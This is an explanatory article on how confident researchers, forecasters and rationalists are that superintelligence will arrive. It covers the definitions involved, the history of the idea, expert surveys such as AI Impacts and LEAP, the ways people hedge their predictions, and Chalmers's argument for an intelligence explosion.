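# Confidence and hedging about superintelligence: what researchers, forecasters and rationalists believe, why they qualify it, and whether certainty is rational

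## What does it mean to be confident that superintelligence is coming?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion. Nobody has built such a system. Many people who work on AI expect that somebody will, but most qualify this prediction with a probability, an "if", a loose date or a "may". Some of these qualifications express doubt about whether superintelligence will arrive at all, while others express doubt about something else, such as the year or what governments will allow.

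### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. This excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) kept much the same standard and added a higher one, "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places artificial superintelligence (ASI) somewhere between the two, at a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The choice of standard affects how confident anyone can be. Any system that meets the higher standard also meets the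 lower one, so the higher standard can't be more likely to be met, and two people who give probabilities of 90% and 60% may have different systems in mind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but people use this term inconsistently too. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent, George Musser reported that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, while the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach denied that today's systems qualify. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the early language models were general but barely articulate. He also said that many people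 now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. It is one of several routes to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* lists three others: scaling up AGI, finding a new paradigm, and combining many AI agents into a collective.

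A credence is the probability that someone assigns to a claim, and a credence of about 95% or more counts as near-certainty. Calibration is how closely someone's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many claims a 90% probability, nine in ten of them come true. Measuring calibration takes many claims, so whether superintelligence arrives by 2035 cannot by itself show that a forecaster who gave it 60% was badly calibrated.

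### From Good to Bostrom

In 1951, Alan Turing thought it probable that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, according to a timeline in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all such activities could design better machines than humans can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good was less sure about the date, writing only that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted both of Good's claims and predicted greater-than-human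 intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge called its arrival the Singularity because existing models of the future would fail beyond that point.

Members of the Extropians mailing list debated Vinge's essay at length in September 1998, and Hal Finney (1998), in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, asked whether humans could understand superintelligent minds any better than insects understand people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the website LessWrong in 2009. The rationalist community, people who try to reason with explicit probabilities and who have discussed superintelligence since the 2000s, grew around it and related blogs. Yudkowsky began *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and asked how fast intelligence would grow if machines kept reinvesting it in their own improvement.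 Bostrom's 2014 book then brought the subject to general readers and the heads of technology companies. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) distinguish a "strong" belief that AI will inevitably transform society from a "weak" belief that it probably will. They put Vinge in the strong camp and Bostrom in the weak one, because Bostrom thought it likely, but not guaranteed, that technological trends would continue and that superintelligence would prove feasible.

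### Five claims under one sentence

"Superintelligence is coming" can stand for any of these beliefs:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. People will build it if AI development continues.
3. People will build it by a given date.
4. It will follow quickly after human-level AI.
5. It will be catastrophic.

Vinge treats the first two differently in his essay. "Well, maybe it won't happen at all," he conceded, citing John Searle's and Roger Penrose's arguments against machine minds and the conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. But a few lines later he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge had some doubt that the Singularity was possible but almost none that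 people would bring it about if it was, so the inevitability that Fisher and Severini find in his essay is conditional.

The second claim is conditional on development continuing, which is now politically contested. The signatories described in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* want nobody to build superintelligence, at least for now. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported at the end of November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent it becomes, with safeguards before each step up. Because development might stop, someone can be nearly certain of the second claim but much less sure that superintelligence is coming. Suppose they are 95% sure that continued development would produce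 superintelligence, but only 70% sure that development will continue that far. If a halt would rule superintelligence out, their credence that anyone will ever build it is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%.

Bostrom's 1998 paper, with the postscripts he added up to 2008, takes a position on all five. He treated superintelligence as feasible. He thought one could "pretty confidently" say that people would choose to develop it, given the economic and military rewards, but softened this to "probably" if nobody could guarantee the machines' safety. He expected it soon after human-level AI. Even without better software, an AI's thinking speed would double every eighteen months if its hardware speed did, and one machine could copy skills from another without repeating the training. He called it contentious whether anyone could guarantee that such machines would do no harm. He was more cautious about the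 date. In the abstract he offered "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, which readers could easily take for a forecast. In 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that all things considered he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance.

Those opinions are consistent with one another. Under probability theory, a person's credence that superintelligence will be built by 2033 can't be higher than their credence that it will ever be built, which can't be higher than their credence that it is possible. This ordering doesn't extend to claims about speed and catastrophe, because people usually mean them as conditional on superintelligence being built. Someone could give superintelligence a 1% chance of ever existing and still be sure that it would be a disaster if it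 did.

How quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence needs its own credence, because it connects forecasts of the two. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says that AI of human-level generality is "likely to quickly result" in superintelligence. Readers who accept this can take whatever date they expect for AGI and forecast superintelligence slightly later. Those who expect a long interval may be confident of AGI within five years and still have little idea when superintelligence would follow. *From AGI to ASI* is a study of this interval, including the frictions and bottlenecks that might lengthen it.

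People most often confuse other claims about superintelligence with the claim that it will be catastrophic. The LessWrong essay *Varieties of Doom* complains that people use "doom" for about seven different outcomes, some milder than death and some worse, and switch between them, so they seem to agree more than they do. Probability estimates can mislead in the same way. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years "a reasonable number", and also as putting the existential risk above 50%. These estimates can both be true, because the first covers only twenty years and the second has no time limit.

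### What was 98% certain?

This confusion was central to an exchange on LessWrong in October 2025. Joe Rogero had just completed *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of posts that grew out of replies to reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The sequence argues that AI companies will make their systems extremely capable well before anyone knows how to make them safe. In an afterword to the final post, Rogero wrote that about 98% confidence that superintelligence kills everyone did not seem poorly calibrated, because so many separate arguments led to that conclusion.

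A reader asked whether it was appropriate to be about 98% sure of reaching superintelligence "in the coming years", and suggested that more verifiable predictions would help show good calibration. Rogero replied that it depended on how many years counted as "coming", and gave a credence below 98% for the next five years. The 98% applied "if anyone builds it", using anything remotely like current methods.

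The reader's mistake was easy to make, because Rogero's sentence about the 98% left out the "if" in the book's title. Without it, the number seems to cover the arrival of superintelligence as well as its consequences. "Less than 98%" could mean 90% or 10%, depending on how likely superintelligence is to arrive. Someone who accepted Rogero's 98% and gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within five years would put the chance of both at 49%. With a 10% chance of arrival, the figure drops to just under 10%. Two people who both accept the 98% could therefore disagree by a factor of five about how likely disaster is in that period.

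Another LessWrong post, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, defends the same book with a further distinction. According to the post, Yudkowsky and Soares assert that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should believe this with more than 90% probability. The distinction is sound, since a claim can be true even when the evidence for it is weak. But when an author makes a prediction without saying how likely it is, most readers will assume the author is highly confident.

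### Four ways to hedge

Hedging means qualifying a claim, and people who talk about superintelligence do it in four main ways. The most transparent is to state a lower probability, as in "There is a 70% chance of superintelligence by 2040." Good's "more probable than not" is also this kind of hedge, although it gives only a minimum probability. Listeners can see how much doubt the speaker has, and they can score the forecast later if it includes a date.

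A condition works differently, because it can leave the speaker's confidence unchanged. A person could have 99% credence in the statement "Unless governments stop it, superintelligence is coming," even though it sounds cautious, because the doubt is about what governments will do. Rogero's "if anyone builds it" is such a condition, so estimating how likely the outcome is also requires the probability that someone will build it.

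Someone who gives only a vague date can sound certain that superintelligence is coming while committing to very little. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Tom Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, pointed out that the singularity has no set date and no agreed, measurable threshold, so it is hard to say what would prove Altman wrong. In 1993, Vinge noted the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

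Last, some claims about superintelligence are softened with words like "may". Experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", according to the headline of John Croxton's article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). The wording in *From AGI to ASI* is more guarded: "it cannot be ruled out that AI progress might continue to accelerate". Someone could agree with that sentence whether they gave continued acceleration a 3% chance or a 90% chance.

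## How confident are researchers and forecasters?

Researchers who survey experts ask for numbers instead of words like "may" and "soon", but most of those numbers concern AGI. Nearly all of the few estimates for superintelligence assume that human-level AI already exists. On that assumption, the median expert put the chance of superintelligence within the next thirty years at 60% or 75%, depending on the survey. Neither figure is close to certainty, though attendees of 2012 AGI conferences gave a median of 90%.

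### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of experts about when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, which they defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom and Müller also asked how likely it was that, once such a machine existed, machine intelligence would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. This is nearly superintelligence, though "most professions" covers less than virtually all cognitive tasks. The median answers were 10% within two years of such a machine existing and 75% within thirty.

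So most respondents expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI, but few expected it to follow immediately. Someone who held the median view on both questions would have put the overall chance of superintelligence by 2105 at roughly two in three (0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675), provided the thirty-year estimate held whenever human-level AI arrived.

The four groups differed widely. The 90% for thirty years came from the "AGI" group, people who had attended the AGI conferences. The median was 50% in the "TOP100" group, drawn from the hundred most-cited researchers in AI. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy is unlikely to go to a conference about it, so the AGI group was partly self-selected for belief. But the most-cited researchers weren't necessarily better judges of this question, because they had earned their citations for technical work on existing AI, which need not involve thinking about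 what would follow a human-level machine.

The research group AI Impacts later asked machine-learning researchers similar questions, but started from a more demanding milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that, within thirty years of that milestone, machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", which is a fair description of superintelligence. The median respondent also gave an 80% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically in the same thirty years, for example by a factor of ten.

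The gap between this 60% and Bostrom and Müller's 75% is no evidence that experts became more doubtful over the decade. The two surveys had different respondents and different targets. The 60% is for machines that already beat human workers at everything, so they have less far to go, but becoming "vastly better" at "all professions" is also harder than greatly surpassing humans in most of them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the next AI Impacts survey, which 2,778 researchers with papers in leading AI venues answered in autumn 2023. Some of them judged this argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Only 9% thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, meaning a probability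 above 80%. Another 20% called it likely, 24% gave it about an even chance, 24% called it unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. The median was "about even", as in 2022, but the answers were spread so evenly that no view was typical. Researchers who doubt this argument may still expect superintelligence, since an intelligence explosion is only one route to it.

People who work on national security seem to expect a much shorter interval between AGI and superintelligence. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, describing the results in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, said most respondents expected "AGI-like systems within a few very short years", with superintelligence following closely. Few of Bostrom and Müller's experts would have agreed about the interval. The institute's *AI and the Future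 of National Security* (2026) presents the survey as a record of what practitioners believe, on the grounds that misjudging AI leads them to rely on it too much in some areas and too little in others. The institute did not set out to find the best forecasters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the project. The survey is good evidence that the expectation has spread beyond AI companies, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

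### Forecasts of AGI

Any superintelligence would also count as AGI, unless the definition of AGI adds further requirements, such as a low price. So someone can't consistently give superintelligence a higher probability than AGI by the same date.

Researchers at University College London came close to asking about certainty when they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before the appearance of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. The survey set no date, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2300 could agree. Agreement also doesn't show how confident each respondent was, because some people would agree at 80% confidence and others only at 99%.

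Views about policy are an even weaker guide to how confident researchers are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher who gives superintelligence only a 10% chance could favour this if the consequences looked bad enough, and another who is nearly certain of superintelligence could want it sooner.

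The best current source of probabilities for specific dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. It regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters. The institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who were highly accurate on the public site Good Judgment Open. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks,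 asked attendees a similar question. The table compares both with the 2023 survey of AI authors.

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI authors, autumn 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 attendees, February 2026 | AI can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, physical ones included | 50% chance by 2033 |
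| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AI on sale beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, 2050 |

LEAP's median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80%, the median probability that AGI arrives before 2100, removes the assumption and leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are approximate, since the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median year are probably different people. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates what the panel believes. Superforecasters, who have no professional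 stake in AI, also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047 if it does arrive by then.

The remaining 20% covers more than doubt about the technology. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A forecaster could be sure of the technology and still think the panel might keep disagreeing, or that the machines might be skilled enough but cost ten times as much as people. A footnote to the results also gives a stronger definition of AGI, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would be much closer to superintelligence, but the 80% and the years are answers to the question about 90th-percentile professionals.

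LEAP panellists also placed AI's impact in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to Level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to Level 9, the level of agriculture, and 11% to Level 10, which Silver compares to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave Level 10 an average of 8.5%. Superintelligence could exist in 2040 without having had time to change the world that much, so these aren't probabilities of superintelligence, but they suggest that most panellists don't expect it to have transformed society by then.

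That view is changing slowly. Among panellists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants gave a second answer within one level of their first.

Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security expected AGI far sooner than LEAP's respondents did. Asked when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, half of them named a year between 2031 and 2036, and 73% named 2035 or earlier. Differences in definition can explain part of the gap. LEAP's definition requires AGI to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Summit's allows it to fail at almost a tenth of roles. But the Summit's definition also includes physical jobs such as construction work and barbering, and several attendees said this pushed their answers later, in one case by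 one to three years. The two groups would probably still be more than a decade apart if they had answered the same question.

Two founders of Google DeepMind were even more confident in autumn 2026. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. On 25 November, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Both men deserve to be taken seriously because they see systems that the public can't, though the careers they have spent trying to build AGI are a reason to discount their optimism somewhat. Neither forecast is about superintelligence. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is also at the lower end of what AGI might mean, so his 65% can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts for a system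 that beats nine in ten professionals.

### All tasks or all occupations

The largest problem with the AI Impacts numbers is that two questions about nearly the same thing produced forecasts 69 years apart. The researchers asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues found that respondents put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second only by 2116.

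An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one very complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks, but the forecast for occupations was 69 years later. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. But since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same opinions, and the gap must come mostly from the wording.

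The word "tasks" may make people think of short, well-defined pieces of work like those in benchmarks, while "occupations" may make them think of responsibility, physical presence and clients who prefer a human. The instructions told respondents to consider only what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, but these associations may still have affected their answers. Neither date is obviously the better guide to what AI researchers think. Many of them probably had no settled view and formed one when they saw the question.

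The choice between the two dates shifts the forecast for superintelligence by decades. In the 2022 survey, the chance that vastly superhuman machines would follow within thirty years was put at 60%. Combined with the 2047 date, that gives at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077 (0.50 × 0.60). With the 2116 date, the same calculation gives 30% by 2146. Both dates come from the same survey, so people can cite it as evidence that AI researchers expect either a short or a long timeline.

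AI Impacts also asked the question in two forms. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by a given year, and the other half gave the year by which it would have a given probability. Both forms should give the same probability curve if people's beliefs are consistent, but people who name years tend to give earlier forecasts than people who name probabilities. The researchers therefore pool the two sets of answers, which is a sensible compromise but produces a figure that no respondent gave.

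Number formats can matter even more when the probabilities are small. In work that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. We can infer little from this about AGI forecasts, which mostly fall in the middle of the scale, where people find percentages easier to use. But statements of near-certainty may also be unreliable, because few people have practice in telling 95% from 99.9%, just as few can tell 5% from 0.1%.

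### Questions that assume the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually be built, which not every AI researcher accepts.

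The objection is partly right. A conditional question is legitimate, since a respondent who thinks human-level AI is impossible can still say what would follow if it existed. But such a respondent has nowhere to record the more important opinion, that it is impossible, and readers often drop the condition when they repeat the result. In the 2022 survey, the 60% chance of vastly superhuman machines applies only if there are already machines better than human workers at everything, so it is false to report that researchers think there is a 60% chance of vastly superhuman machines. The survey's dates for machines better than human workers also assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption.

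The Summit's question presupposes more than any of these. It asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, and someone who thinks AGI will probably never exist has no year to give. LEAP first asked for the probability of AGI before 2100 and only then for the year, so doubters could answer with a low probability.

Dietterich's refusal also affected the survey's results, because when researchers who reject a survey's premises decline to take part, the remaining respondents are more likely to accept those premises. This would make the field look more confident than it is, although we can't tell from one refusal how often this happened.

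### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, also had a wording problem. The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard problems in a new way. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

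But nobody can recover the panellists' probabilities from these answers alone, because a forecast of a vote share isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. A panellist who is almost certain that progress will fall short of the rapid scenario, but expects 23% of colleagues to judge it more generously, should answer 23%. Another might see a 60% chance of an unmistakable singularity by 2030, in which case everyone would choose "rapid", and a 40% chance of almost no progress, in which case nobody would. They could reasonably enter 100%, the most likely vote share, or 60%, the probability-weighted average.

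After critics pointed this out in November 2025, the institute changed its report. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI in 2030 most closely mirrors the rapid scenario, according to a comment under the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The number is the same, but it is no longer presented as the probability of rapid progress.

No instrument can measure whether "rapid progress" has happened, so the institute had good reason to use the panel as its judge. The panel's verdict gives the question a definite answer, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasters. The institute's later question about AGI kept the panel as judge but asked for the *probability* that more than half of it would agree. The resulting 80% is therefore a probability, though it is about how the panel would vote.

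Critics also complained that the list had no scenario below "slow". Anyone who expected less progress had to choose "slow" as the nearest option, and readers could mistake that choice for a forecast of AI that does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers this case, and that some panellists had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. If informed people disagree about what AI could do in 2025, their forecasts for 2030 will differ partly for that reason.

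### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 completed the survey. The views of the other 85% are unknown and could change the result greatly. If respondents gave an event an average probability of 60%, and nonrespondents would have given it 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 34.5% (0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 30). The survey could also understate the average, since academics and junior staff may be more likely to reply than senior people at the leading companies, who see the newest systems first.

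Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives some evidence against a large bias. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues, yet respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones. The results therefore don't depend on which part of the field was surveyed, but people who reply may still differ from people who don't.

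Attendees polled at the Summit on Existential Security gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, but their views shouldn't be taken as expert opinion in general. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to spend their careers making it safe, and those who worry about AI but don't expect AGI soon often work under another label, such as AI ethics. One critic called the process an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, circulate influential memos, poll the attendees and present the result as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the sample leans towards people who already take these risks seriously, but thought that many had answered before they read the memos. Coverage was uneven even within AI safety, where an attendee estimated that about half of five distinct schools of thought were decently represented. The median is still worth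 having because this community does much of the writing about superintelligence.

No sample avoids this problem entirely, because nobody is an expert on superintelligence the way a cardiologist is an expert on hearts. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters have proven records, but on questions that were settled within months or a few years, such as elections and conflicts. LEAP's main strength is that it asks both groups. Both put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 80%, which is mildly reassuring, although they read the same public arguments and could share the same mistakes.

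### Doubt within experts and between them

A median forecast of 2050 could come from experts who all think 2050 is most likely but are very unsure, or from experts who are each sure of a different year. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about half of the variation in forecasts by the experts on its panel comes from the uncertainty each expert reports, and about half from disagreement between experts.

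If variation means variance, the square of the standard deviation, each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts can be added together. Suppose each expert's forecast for AGI has a standard deviation of ten years around a central year, and the central years also have a standard deviation of ten years across experts. The pooled forecast then has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, which is a standard deviation of about 14 years. A single expert's forecast includes only half of that variance. If the experts settled every disagreement and all moved to the average year, half the variance would remain, because each would still be unsure by about ten years either way.

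The finding covers LEAP's questions as a whole, not superintelligence in particular, where both kinds of doubt are probably larger. It still helps correct two common misreadings of expert surveys. Some of the spread in answers comes from people with definite and opposed views, so a wide spread doesn't mean that everybody is guessing. Close agreement doesn't show confidence either. The Summit attendees' median years for AGI were close together, but each was the midpoint of an attendee's own probability distribution, which might have been very wide. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for short timelines, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

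Researchers and forecasters disagree even on questions that will soon be settled. In late 2025, panellists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted how well AI would score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early. The institute now plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like this and examine their views on other topics, which would allow it to give their forecasts more weight than a simple median does.

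A median also doesn't show how many experts are nearly certain. Suppose that 45 of 100 experts give superintelligence a 99% chance of ever existing and the other 55 give it 60%. The median is 60%, just as it would be if all 100 had said 60%, even though nearly half are almost certain. The thirty-year question in Bostrom and Müller's survey had a somewhat similar problem, since its combined median of 75% hid the difference between one group at 90% and another at 50%. Counting the experts who are nearly certain would require the full distribution of answers to a question about whether superintelligence will *ever* exist, with no deadline and no assumption that human-level AI comes first.

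## What is the case for treating superintelligence as near-certain?

People who are nearly certain of superintelligence argue from what machines can do, how many people are trying to build them, and how AI might speed up its own development. They rarely rely on surveys. Their arguments are strongest for the claims that superintelligence is possible and that people will build it if development continues. The arguments about speed and dates are weaker, although important new evidence for them appeared in November 2026.

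### No ceiling at the human level

The most secure argument is that intelligence doesn't stop at the human level, the first key point in *The Problem*. The brain is a physical organ that runs on about 20 watts, and evolution produced it without planning. If intelligence arises from physical processes, other physical systems can have it too. Human brains also had to be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were the most intelligent systems that physics allows.

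Computers lack several of the brain's limits. Engineers can give a program more memory or run it on faster chips, but nobody can make a person think ten times faster. A company can also copy a trained AI model as often as its hardware allows, while every new surgeon has to train for decades. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* compares an advanced system with these advantages to "a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses", though one that still couldn't solve every problem.

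Copies alone may not be enough, because quantity can't always replace quality. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. A million copies of an average researcher would do a huge amount of work, but they might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would.

Go provides direct evidence that machines can surpass the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. A later version that learned only by playing against itself took three days to become stronger than the one that beat Lee. Machines went from beating a good professional to beating the world's best player in under two years. But crossing the whole human range took far longer, because programs had been playing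 Go badly since the 1960s. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times without outside help. It can't practise persuasion or medical research that way.

These facts strongly support the claim that superintelligence is possible. They don't quite prove it, because a superintelligence must greatly exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some tasks have little room for improvement. For example, an adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be better at it. The argument depends on few important tasks being like this, which seems likely for science and engineering, where human experts often fail.

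### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) went further in *The Singularity*, arguing that superintelligence will arrive unless something intervenes. Chalmers used "AI" for machines of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

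1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. Here, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so an accurate enough emulation of it would be intelligent, and people should eventually be able to make one. The other is that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well.

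The second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers expected AI to come from an "extendible" method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't improve the method enough to produce children cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Language models have made Chalmers's expectation more plausible since 2010, because developers have kept improving them with more computing power and data and better training.

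For the third premise, Chalmers built on Good's reasoning that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design a successor better than itself. The argument requires gains in intelligence to bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that was 10% more intelligent were only 5% better at designing its successor, each improvement could be smaller than the last, and the series might level off before it reached AI++.

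Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or an effective ban would count. The category doesn't cover every possible failure, because the argument would then be empty. For example, if intelligence had a natural limit just above the human level, that would make the third premise false instead of counting as a defeater.

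The argument supports the claim that people will build superintelligence if development continues and, more weakly, the claim that it will follow quickly after human-level AI. It can't make superintelligence near-certain without an estimate of how likely defeaters are, and Chalmers didn't think facts about AI could rule them out. He was also uncertain about dates, and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

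### Many builders and several routes

A single failed project would not prevent superintelligence if others were still trying. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* points to the tens of thousands of researchers and engineers pursuing advanced AI. MIRI argues that if making current models larger stops working, they will look for other algorithms. Yudkowsky's best guess is that developers need zero to two more innovations as significant as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

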